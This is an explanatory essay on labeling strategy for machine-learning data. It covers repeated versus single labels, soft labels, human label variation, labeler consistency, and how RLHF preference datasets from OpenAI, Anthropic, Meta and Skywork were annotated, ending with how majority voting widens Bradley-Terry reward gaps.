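The same formula shows how adaptive labeling can go wrong. An item that reliable workers would split 60 to 40 needs 25 times as many labels as a clear one, and an item they would split 55 to 45 needs 100 times as many. If 5% of the items would split 55 to 45 and the rest are clear, reaching the same error rate on every item would take 84% of the labels for that 5%.

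Khetan and Oh define the correct answer as the one that most workers would give, so the money spent on an ambiguous item goes toward finding out which of two reasonable readings is slightly more popular. Sheng and colleagues' label-uncertainty score has the same weakness. It falls quickly for 60-to-40 splits, but for an even split it stays at 0.5 whether the item has ten votes or a thousand.

A limit on the number of labels per item keeps evenly split items from using too much of the budget. An item that reaches the limit without a clear majority is a good one to send to an expert or to use in checking the instructions. The limit can be low. If labelers are right 70% of the time, a two-vote lead takes 3.45 labels on average, and an evenly split item takes only 4. A ten-vote lead takes about 25 labels at 70% accuracy and 100 on an evenly split item.

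### Selected items are a biased sample

Relabeling suspicious items also distorts estimates of labeler accuracy. In the earlier example, where the model is right on 80% of photographs and labelers on 70%, a second labeler would agree with the first on 58% of randomly chosen photographs, which correctly implies an accuracy of 70%. On photographs where the first label contradicts the model, the second labeler would agree with the first only 45% of the time. A team that estimated accuracy from those photographs would conclude that its labelers were no better than chance.

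ActiveLab has a mild version of this problem. It estimates each labeler's reliability from items with more than one label, many of which it selected because they looked suspicious. Collecting two labels for each item in a small random sample avoids this bias, and the team can keep that sample separate from the items it relabels for other reasons.

Using a model to select items can also leave errors in place. A model that has learned to mistake murals for storefronts predicts the same wrong labels, so those murals are never selected for relabeling. In a test set, this favors the model used for selection. If a team rechecks only the items on which its model disagrees with the label, corrections can raise the model's score but not lower it, and wrong labels that match the model's mistakes stay in the test.

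## What if an item has no single right answer?

Under adaptive labeling, a team can collect dozens of labels for an ambiguous item just to find out which of two reasonable readings is slightly more popular. It might be more useful to know how popular each reading is. For the sentences about waves of technology, a majority vote records entailment, as it would if all 100 labelers had agreed. A soft label, a training target that gives each answer a probability, keeps the split of 0.82 for entailment, 0.17 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction.

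### The case for keeping disagreement

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2013 and 2015 that disagreement among labelers often carries information about the item. They linked this disagreement to ambiguity in the text and treated the labels on an item as a range of reasonable interpretations.

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Barbara Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. A single answer makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?" If the training labels, the model and the test all allow only one answer per item, nobody will notice that other answers are missing. Some teams drop items with low agreement instead of voting on them, but Plank points out that this wastes data and can produce worse models.

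Plank also suggests that a team might need fewer items if each had many labels, because each item would then provide more information. That would favor repeated labeling, but she presents the idea as a hypothesis and calls balancing the number of items against the number of labelers an open challenge.

A lot of disagreement may come from careless work or poor instructions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) accepts that legitimate variation exists but notes that errors can occur alongside it, and that in some tasks they may account for more of the disagreement. Recruitment figures support this. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge sentence pairs, and about 40% failed an entry test of five easy items. Without that test, these workers' answers would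 have looked like differences of opinion.

One way to separate the two is to ask labelers later whether they still stand by their answers, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for 500 sentence pairs. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used this data to compare two definitions of error: a label that differs from the consensus, and a label that its own author later rejects. Their regression results imply roughly these error rates for a typical labeler:

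| | Clear items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 6% | 35% |
| Labeler later rejects the label | 8% | 6% |

People departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous items, but they were no more likely to change their minds about those labels, as one would expect if they had read the sentences differently and meant the labels they gave. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Chew and colleagues used the labeling patterns themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

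### Asking the same person twice

One label per item can't show why people disagree, because random mistakes and real ambiguity can produce the same mixture of answers.

Many labels per item can show whether disagreement comes from more than random mistakes. If random mistakes at a constant rate were the only cause of disagreement, every item would have about the same split. When some items split 99 to 1 and others 55 to 45, something about the items must be responsible. But the items that split 55 to 45 could be ambiguous, or they could be hard questions that many people get wrong.

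Asking the same person again adds a different kind of evidence. Let q be the probability that a particular person answers yes to an item, and let θ be the average of q over everyone. Two different people disagree with probability 2θ(1−θ), while one person gives two different answers with an average probability of 2q(1−q). The difference between these is

$$2\theta(1-\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[2q(1-q)\right] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

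which measures how much people differ from one another in a lasting way. Here are three explanations for an item with a 70-to-30 split:

| What lies behind the split | Two people disagree | One person changes answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes a random mistake 30% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 75% hold one view, 25% the other, and all slip 10% of the time | 42% | 18% |
| 70% hold one view, 30% the other, and nobody slips | 42% | 0% |

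In the middle case, 18/42 of the disagreement, or 43%, comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. The rest comes from settled differences.

The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. It also doesn't show whether a person's consistent disagreement with others is legitimate. Someone who consistently misreads the instructions will pass, and so will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive". But a careful person who is torn between two readings may change their answer and look careless.

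### How consistent are people about chatbot answers?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two datasets where people give scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which has scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs, but the median labeler had conflicting scores on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be true only if some people with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest, so the 20% figure may understate how inconsistent the typical labeler is.

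In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. On these, 71% of the repeated ratings stayed within 15 points of each other, and 17% moved by more than 30. One person rated a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. (A higher figure in the paper, 36% inconsistent, includes four pairs of prompts that really did differ in harmfulness.)

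Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave identical answers different scores. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the counts show what kinds of inconsistency occur but not how common it is. In 25 cases, the content gave people little to have an opinion about. For example, one labeler scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, people could reasonably have applied different standards. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like misreading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

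Buying more labels for the reply to "Hello" would give a precise average of scores that mean very little, so a team would do better to drop such items.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks. They may also bias the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will necessarily be consistent. People also probably vary more when scoring out of 100 than when choosing between two answers, so these rates may not carry over to preference pairs.

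### How many labels does it take to measure a split?

If a share θ of people would answer yes to an item, the share among k independent labels has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{k}}.$$

For an item that divides people 60 to 40, this gives:

| Labels on the item | Standard error of the share | Chance that the less popular answer leads | Items covered by 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
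| 3 | 0.28 | 35% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 17% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% | 30 |

Three labels give almost no information about how annotators split on an item. Ten can distinguish a 60–40 split from near-unanimity but not from an even split, and even 100 leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 370 labels on one item. For the same reason, testing how well models predict splits takes many labels per item. For safety ratings of chatbot conversations, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that measures based on whole distributions worked best with 40 to 100 labels per item.

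### Learning splits from single labels

A team that wants to train a model may not need to measure the split on any particular item. Suppose 100 sentence pairs are so similar that the model treats them alike, and each has one label. Sixty of the labels are yes and forty are no. Log loss, the usual training penalty for classifiers, charges the model −ln q for a yes label if it gave yes a probability of q, and −ln(1−q) for a no label. The average penalty is

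$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The average loss is smallest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A confident prediction of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.98. The model therefore learns the 60-to-40 split even though nobody measured it on any item. Putting all hundred labels on one pair would teach the model the same split but leave the other 99 pairs unlabeled.

This works only if the model can recognize which items divide people in similar ways. If people split over a remark because of sarcasm unlike anything else in the data, the remark needs its own labels. The model also has to avoid memorizing its labels, since a network that assigns a probability near 1 to every label it has seen doesn't learn how people split.

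Single labels can also provide a partial check of the model's predictions. Among new items for which the model predicts 60% yes, about 60% of the labels should be yes. A match confirms the predictions only for the group as a whole, because some items could split 80 to 20 and others 40 to 60.

### Fifty labels per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H to test whether soft labels help. They paid 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 each to sort 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes. This gave 511,400 labels, about 51 per image, for less than $4,000.

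They trained eight types of image network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the human vote shares (soft labels) or the single correct class as the target. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 84.5% with soft labels and 83.5% without. On a set of less similar images, in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses, accuracy was 51.4% with soft labels and 49.4% without. Soft labels improved log loss more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second, mainly because networks trained on them were less confident when they were wrong.

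The gains in accuracy are small for 51 times as many labels. The comparison also kept the set of images fixed. The same money could have bought one label on each of half a million images, which would almost certainly have raised accuracy by more than a percentage point or two.

A further experiment helps to show where the benefit comes from. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the 50,000 other images and trained them further on CIFAR-10H with different targets. The table gives the results for VGG, one of the eight types, measured by log loss against the human vote shares on images it hadn't seen:

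| Target for further training | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The single correct class | 0.54 |
| The average vote shares for the image's class | 0.42 |
| The image's own vote shares | 0.34 |
| One label drawn from the image's votes, redrawn on each pass | 0.35 |

The class averages use only ten soft labels, one for all cats, one for all trucks and so on. They record, for example, how often people mistake cats for dogs. With VGG, they gave 60% of the improvement that came from using each image's own votes. One label on each of the 10,000 images, rather than 51, would be enough to estimate them, since every class has 1,000 images.

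The network in the last row trained on one label per image at a time, but a fresh one on each pass, so over up to 150 passes it could use nearly all of an image's 51 labels. The result therefore doesn't quite support single labeling. It does show that the form of the target hardly matters, since a network trained with log loss can learn the split from individual votes as well as from precise shares.

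### A hundred labels per sentence pair

Language has more real ambiguity than small photographs do. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing datasets. About two thirds of the items were sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two natural language inference datasets, on which only three of the original five labelers had agreed. For the rest, labelers chose which of two events better explains a short story.

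They wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't treat it as a sign of bad work. To control quality, they instead made one item in ten a seeded item with a nearly unanimous answer, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right.

The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Frequent changes are expected after a three-to-two vote, which is about as reliable as a single label because two votes on each side cancel out. Since the researchers had picked the contested pairs, the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full sets the pairs came from.

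Some of the changes were large. One pair describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and adds that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labelers chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The new instructions asked whether the statement was "definitely correct", which may have encouraged the stricter reading. How labelers split can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the item.

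Nie and colleagues also checked whether the splits were repeatable. They had a separate group of people give another 100 labels to 200 items from each dataset, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of votes, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. They compared this with the distance between the votes and the probabilities of several language models, including BERT and its relatives:

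| Compared with the human votes | Story explanations | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second group of 100 people | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| The closest model | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The second group split almost the same way as the first, so the splits don't just reflect who happened to be working that day, though two groups that misunderstood the instructions in the same way would match too. The models did much worse, and on the MNLI pairs none of them beat a guess of one third for each answer.

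This is a problem for the idea that models can learn splits from single labels, because the models had trained on more than 900,000 sentence pairs, most with one label. But the test wasn't quite fair. In SNLI, a writer invents one sentence to fit each of the three answers, and most training labels record only the answer the writer had in mind. Even a perfect learner couldn't have recovered the readers' split from these labels, because they aren't a sample of readers' judgments. The test pairs were also unusually contested.

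### More labels or more cases?

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) studied the trade-off directly in *More Labels or Cases?*, using the 1,514 SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They assumed that each pair has one true answer, which labelers sometimes miss, and estimated how often people give each label for each possible true answer. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, but it uses one confusion matrix for all labelers because ChaosNLI doesn't record who gave which label.

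Gruber and colleagues then varied the number of pairs and the number of labels per pair. They could estimate the boundaries between the three answers reasonably well from a few pairs with many labels, but not from many pairs with few labels. Additional labels helped less as the number of labels grew. They conclude that multiple labels are crucial for analyzing uncertainty.

Their method needs repeated labels because it has to estimate eight numbers: two for how common the answers are and six for the confusion matrix. With one label per pair, the data give only the overall shares of the three answers, or two independent numbers. Two labels per pair can combine in six ways and give five independent numbers, which is still too few. Three labels give nine, which is barely enough even with unlimited pairs.

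However, the method uses only the votes, not the sentences, so it can't pool the labels of two pairs that raise the same question, as a language model might. The result applies to teams that want to understand the votes themselves, and is much weaker evidence about how to train a model.

It's also striking that a paper Plank co-wrote treats a 53-to-46 vote as confusion about a hidden truth. Gruber and colleagues justify this for SNLI by pointing out that the writer of each item had one answer in mind. Most ambiguous items have no writer whose intended answer could settle the question.

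### Predicting each labeler

Another approach is to predict how each labeler would answer. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 people had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They point out that voting can make labels inconsistent. If one group of labelers considers a phrase offensive and another doesn't, the same phrase may count as hate speech in some posts but not others, depending on who labeled each post.

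Their model gives BERT 18 separate output layers, one per labeler, on top of a shared representation of the text. Each layer is trained only on the posts its labeler judged. To classify a new post, the model predicts each labeler's answer and takes the majority. It scored an F1 of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on those labels directly, and took about two minutes longer to train. Eighteen separate models scored lower, at 53.5, because some labelers had judged too few posts. The spread of the 18 predictions also matched the labelers' actual disagreement better than an ordinary model's confidence did.

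The gain was less clear for emotions in Reddit comments, which 82 people labeled. Predicting each labeler's answers worked better for two emotions and worse for four. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed people with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it worked better for four and worse for two, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

These results don't by themselves justify repeated labeling, because the model doesn't require more than one label per post. The model needs many labels from each person and a record of who gave them. The 18 labelers could have judged about 86,500 different posts, with one label per post, and still averaged 4,800 labels each. The study didn't test that arrangement, which would be worth trying if the team assigned posts to labelers at random.

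Newer work uses larger language models for the same purpose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with four datasets and two tasks: predicting the vote shares on each item and predicting each labeler's answer. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of labeled items and asked it how particular labelers would judge new ones. The model predicted individual answers well, and combining these answers gave competitive predictions of the vote shares.

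Techniques from mathematics and programming transferred less well. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a reasoning model proposed several distributions and a second model scored each reasoning step for correctness. Choosing the best-scoring proposal has worked well on mathematical problems but not yet on predicting disagreement. This may be because it's hard to judge whether a step is correct when several answers are reasonable.

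### What an average hides

Even an exact soft label can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 80% of a team's labelers belong to one group and 20% to another, and a post offends 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Overall, it offends 26% of labelers, so it gets the same soft label as a post that offends 26% of each group. A majority vote of three labelers would call either post inoffensive 83% of the time, and collecting more votes would only make that result more likely.

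Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. In another study, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. People with that experience are rare on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will nearly always go against them. Testing won't reveal the problem if the test labels are majority votes too. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested on merged labels may reproduce the majority's perspective.

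Measuring a small group's view of a single item takes many labels. Five randomly chosen labelers have a 33% chance of including no one from the smaller group. With 100 labelers, about 20 belong to it, and the estimate of their 90% rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But a team that records each labeler's group can detect a general difference between the groups without repeating any labels. If 3,000 posts get one label each, about 600 labels would come from the smaller group, enough to show whether its members call posts offensive more often.

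If the team doesn't know which groups matter, it can group labelers who tend to agree with one another. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters labelers this way and trains on the clusters, which worked better on subjective tasks than majority voting or a separate model for each person. Agreement can only be measured on items that more than one person has labeled, so this method needs some repeated labels. Everyone could label one shared set of items, and the rest of the dataset could still have one label per item.

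## How many judgments per comparison do preference datasets collect?

Developers who train reward models seem to have mostly settled on one label per comparison (a preference pair that someone has judged). They don't always say so, and any reason they give is usually brief. When two people judge the same pair, they typically pick the same answer 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

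### OpenAI's early datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They had most comparisons judged by just one labeler each, "in order to maximize label throughput". But 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often labelers agreed and show labelers where they disagreed. This resembles the earlier suggestion of labeling most items once and a small sample twice.

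The labelers came from a freelancing platform and two labeling companies. They went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

Two labelers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. On comparisons with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. If errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, a majority of three should agree with the researchers about 78% of the time, so voting worked about as well as expected. The researchers also made mistakes, and under the same assumptions even a perfect labeler would have agreed with them only about 83% of the time. For the same money, collecting three labels on every pair would have cut the dataset to about 21,600 comparisons.

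OpenAI took a similar approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced at least about 200,000 comparisons. Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, "for cost reasons".

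Counting comparisons overstates the size of a dataset like this. The 36 comparisons from one ranking all reflect one person's reading of one prompt, so if that person misread the prompt, many of them will be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem in training. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep the comparisons from each prompt together.

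With only 40 contractors, the reward model might also learn their personal tastes. To test this, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time for the new group, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training data, so personal taste seems to matter only a little. The contractors had all passed a screening test that included agreement with the researchers, and a more varied group might have shown a larger gap.

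### When the labeler writes the prompt

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons from workers on Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. At each turn of a chat, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. The description of this process doesn't give the number of labels per comparison, but it implies one, since the same worker held the conversation and chose between the answers.

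The researchers selected workers mainly by how well they wrote, expecting good writers to be good judges too. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. They had hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return on investment as a smaller dataset with more checking, but they ran no experiment to test this trade-off between more items and better labels. The crowd was also small at first, since roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers began choosing whom to keep.

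Meta used the same arrangement on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), with annotators writing prompts and judging 1,418,091 pairs of answers. In describing the data collection, Meta doesn't say how many labels each comparison received. It says it had annotators choose between two answers, rather than do something more elaborate, mainly to get as many different prompts as possible.

Meta also had a reason to keep buying new comparisons. A reward model can become inaccurate when the chatbot's answers change, so the company collected new pairs every week from the latest versions. A second label on an older pair would have given Meta little information about the current chatbot. The reward models were also still improving when Meta had used all its data.

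These pairs cost more than computer-generated pairs because someone has to write the message. That weakens the earlier assumption that the cost ratio for chatbot answers is close to zero. Suppose two workers would agree 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and workers did. By the squared-signal measure, three labels per pair would then beat one if writing the message cost more than about 1.3 times as much as judging the answers once. At the 72% agreement of OpenAI's summary labelers, the threshold would be about 2.1.

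A second labeler has to read the conversation from the beginning. Meta's examples average about 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 600 words. The writer, who gives the first label, already knows most of this text, so later labels probably take longer.

Repeated labeling isn't really feasible with ordinary chatbot users. Cai and Li note that a platform can't require users to repeat their judgments, and that having experts check so many unique prompts is impractical. A second judge also wouldn't have asked the question and might not know what the user wanted.

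### Few human labels and many machine labels

A more recent approach is to check existing comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million for training. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and language models and reward models checked the rest.

Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did the human labeling. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, less than Lambert's figure of a dollar or more. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, well under the stated limit of 500,000, at a total cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

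Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't state how many people judged each pair. For the machine labels, they asked each language model for several verdicts, merged those, and then merged the results across models so that no single model's bias would dominate. Machine labels are cheap enough to repeat, at $0.05 each in their budgeting example, compared with $0.50 for a human label.

Here are the five datasets side by side:

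| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | Who judged | Agreement | Treatment of disagreement or close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Usually 1, with a shared pool | Trained freelancers and labeling-company workers | 72% between labelers | Researchers discussed cases with labelers |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 6 to 36 per prompt, 33,000 prompts | Mostly 1 | About 40 contractors | 72.6% between training labelers | Mostly no second label to merge |
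| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | About 162,000 | Not stated, apparently 1 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | About 63% between workers and researchers | Dropped the weakest preferences |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Not stated | Annotators who wrote the prompts | Higher for more distinct answers, no figure | Trained for smaller score gaps on close pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million, under 500,000 of them human-verified | Not stated for people | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | 76–81% when people relabeled without AI tools | Discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide |

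Reported dataset sizes can vary by source. Meta counts 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's summary data, nearly three times the original figure, perhaps because Meta's count includes evaluation data that OpenAI also released.

### Strength ratings instead of more votes

Most of these projects asked labelers how strongly they preferred an answer, which provides some of the information that extra votes would. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale. Meta's annotators rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure".

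Meta's results suggest that a single person's rating is a useful guide to how hard a pair is. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model matched the person's choice in 80.7% of pairs where the chosen response was rated significantly better, 67.5% where it was rated better, 60.9% where it was rated slightly better, and 54.7% of the rest. Sorting pairs this finely by vote share would take many labels per pair.

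The teams handled weak preferences differently. Anthropic left out comparisons where the worker gave the weakest rating. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than high-confidence ones but were still worth including. Leaving out workers who often disagreed with the rest didn't help either.

A strength rating can't replace a vote entirely, because someone may strongly prefer an answer that most people dislike. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use both labeler agreement and response time as indirect signs of strength. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, and a website can record the time without buying a second label. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations, it did as well as ordinary training while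 using 61% to 83% of the data, though real response times may be messier.

### Where several labels are common

Developers seem more willing to pay for repeated labels when they are testing a model or an automatic judge of models. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, researchers collected four human preferences on each pair in the set they used to check automatic judges. They gave 50 people a test with ten easy pairs, required at least nine correct answers, and hired 16 of them at $16 an hour.

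*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions, collected an average of 5.2 judgments on each of 900 answers from 468 online workers. The workers judged single answers rather than comparisons. Both sets are small enough that repeating every label was affordable, while five labels on each of Meta's pairs would have required about seven million judgments.

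Some training sets have several labels for every item. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. NVIDIA also had several people judge each item for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. So single labeling is common in training data but far from universal. The small shared pool for quality control is harder to call standard practice, since Stiennon and colleagues are the only ones who clearly describe using one among the five datasets in the table.

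### The reasons developers give

Stiennon and colleagues gave speed as their reason for single labeling, and the InstructGPT paper gave cost. Anthropic's and Meta's preference for variety also favors single labeling, although neither company used it to argue for a particular number of labels per pair. None of these explanations includes an estimate of how much a second label would have helped.

Ouyang and colleagues treat single labeling as a limitation. They suggest that collecting several labels per comparison could reveal where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit them all. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. If a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might want to give that group's labels more weight, but they can't if only someone outside the group has judged the pair.

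In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) examines the reasoning behind such choices in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses reward models. Coyne describes the justifications in technical reports as "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". The table fits that description, since only the two OpenAI projects give both a number of labels and a reason for it.

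Coyne argues that developers need to decide what labelers are for, and distinguishes three roles. In the first, which Coyne calls extension, labelers apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for. Disagreement is then mostly noise, so it makes sense to take a majority vote and to check labelers against the developers. Labelers in OpenAI's two projects mostly fill this role. Ouyang and colleagues say they are training the model on their own preferences as well as the labelers', because they write the instructions and answer questions about hard cases.

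Labelers can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Voting is still reasonable for facts, but the goal with a community's views is to measure how they split, so high agreement isn't a sign of good work. In the third role, labelers have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Developers then need a representative group and a fair way to combine its views. Collecting extra labels from an unrepresentative group wouldn't help.

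Coyne puts Anthropic's project in the evidence category because the company mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On that view, the workers' 63% agreement with the researchers is less damning than it would be at OpenAI, because the workers may have had different but reasonable standards. The disagreement could still reflect careless work.

### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

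The datasets' agreement rates measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's labels were the worst. OpenAI's 72% is the agreement among labelers, while Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between workers and researchers. *HREF* uses leave-one-out agreement, which compares each person with the rest of the group, and gets between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the type of task. The Skywork figures are the agreement between new labels and earlier ones that people had made with the help of search engines and language models. When the relabeling combined language models, human guidance and similar examples, agreement rose to 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, but that process was much like the one that produced the original labels.

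The treatment of ties can also greatly change the result. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs. Both have a preference on 80 pairs, and they agree on 60 of these. On the other 20, one person has a preference and the other sees no difference.

| Treatment of the 20 ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count a tie as a different answer | 60% |
| Make the undecided person choose, in effect at random | 70% |

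Stiennon and colleagues exclude pairs on which either person is indifferent, so their agreement rates are somewhat inflated. Anthropic's rates are also inflated to some extent, because its dataset has no comparisons on which the worker expressed the weakest preference.

The closeness of the answers may matter even more. When Stiennon and colleagues compared their own judgments, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained model. On the easiest, which set a weaker model's summary against a human one, they agreed on about 80%. A dataset with equal numbers of each would show 72.5% agreement, and one with nine hard pairs for every easy pair would show 66.5%, with the same people doing the judging. Agreement can therefore fall as a chatbot improves, if both of its answers are usually good. (Talking helps: the researchers reached about 95% on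 pairs they had discussed, but those were no longer independent judgments.)

Rating scales also make agreement rates hard to compare. Two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, but if they also choose at random among four strengths, they give exactly the same response only one time in eight. Some projects report Krippendorff's alpha instead of a percentage. For a choice between two equally common answers, 72% agreement is an alpha of about 0.44. *HumanAgencyBench* reports an alpha of 0.32 between each person and the average of the others, but those judgments were scores, so this alpha has no simple percentage equivalent.

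The papers also report margins of error differently. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, so their 73% ± 4% for agreement between researchers means a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 81%. Ouyang and colleagues use 95% intervals throughout. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, which gives it a 95% margin of about five points. The Anthropic researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

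A result from InstructGPT suggests that agreement between labelers is a poor measure of their quality. Labelers who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but screening seems unlikely to have made the labelers worse. The two groups may have judged different pairs, or the unscreened group may have relied more on something obvious, such as length. To find out which labelers are better, a team would at least have to give both groups the same pairs and instructions, and include some seeded items.

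## Do repeated judgments produce better reward models?

Whether a second label on a preference pair would pay depends partly on how a reward model learns. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

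$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the logistic formula from Cheng and colleagues' model of labelers, with the score gap in place of the weighted sum. A gap of 0.41 means that 60% of labelers prefer A. Conversely, if a share p of labelers prefer A, the gap is ln(p/(1−p)), so its size depends on how the labelers split. If labelers always chose the better answer, the reward model would learn which answer was better but not by how much, and the gap would keep growing as long as training continued.

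### How voting widens the gap

Suppose a dataset has many similar pairs, and on each, 60% of people prefer A. With one label per pair, 60% of the labels favor A and the model learns a reward gap of 0.41. If three people judge each pair and the team keeps only the majority answer, A wins 64.8% of the time and the gap becomes 0.61. With five people per pair, it becomes 0.77, even though people's preferences are the same.

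| People who prefer A | True gap | Gap from majority of three | Gap from majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

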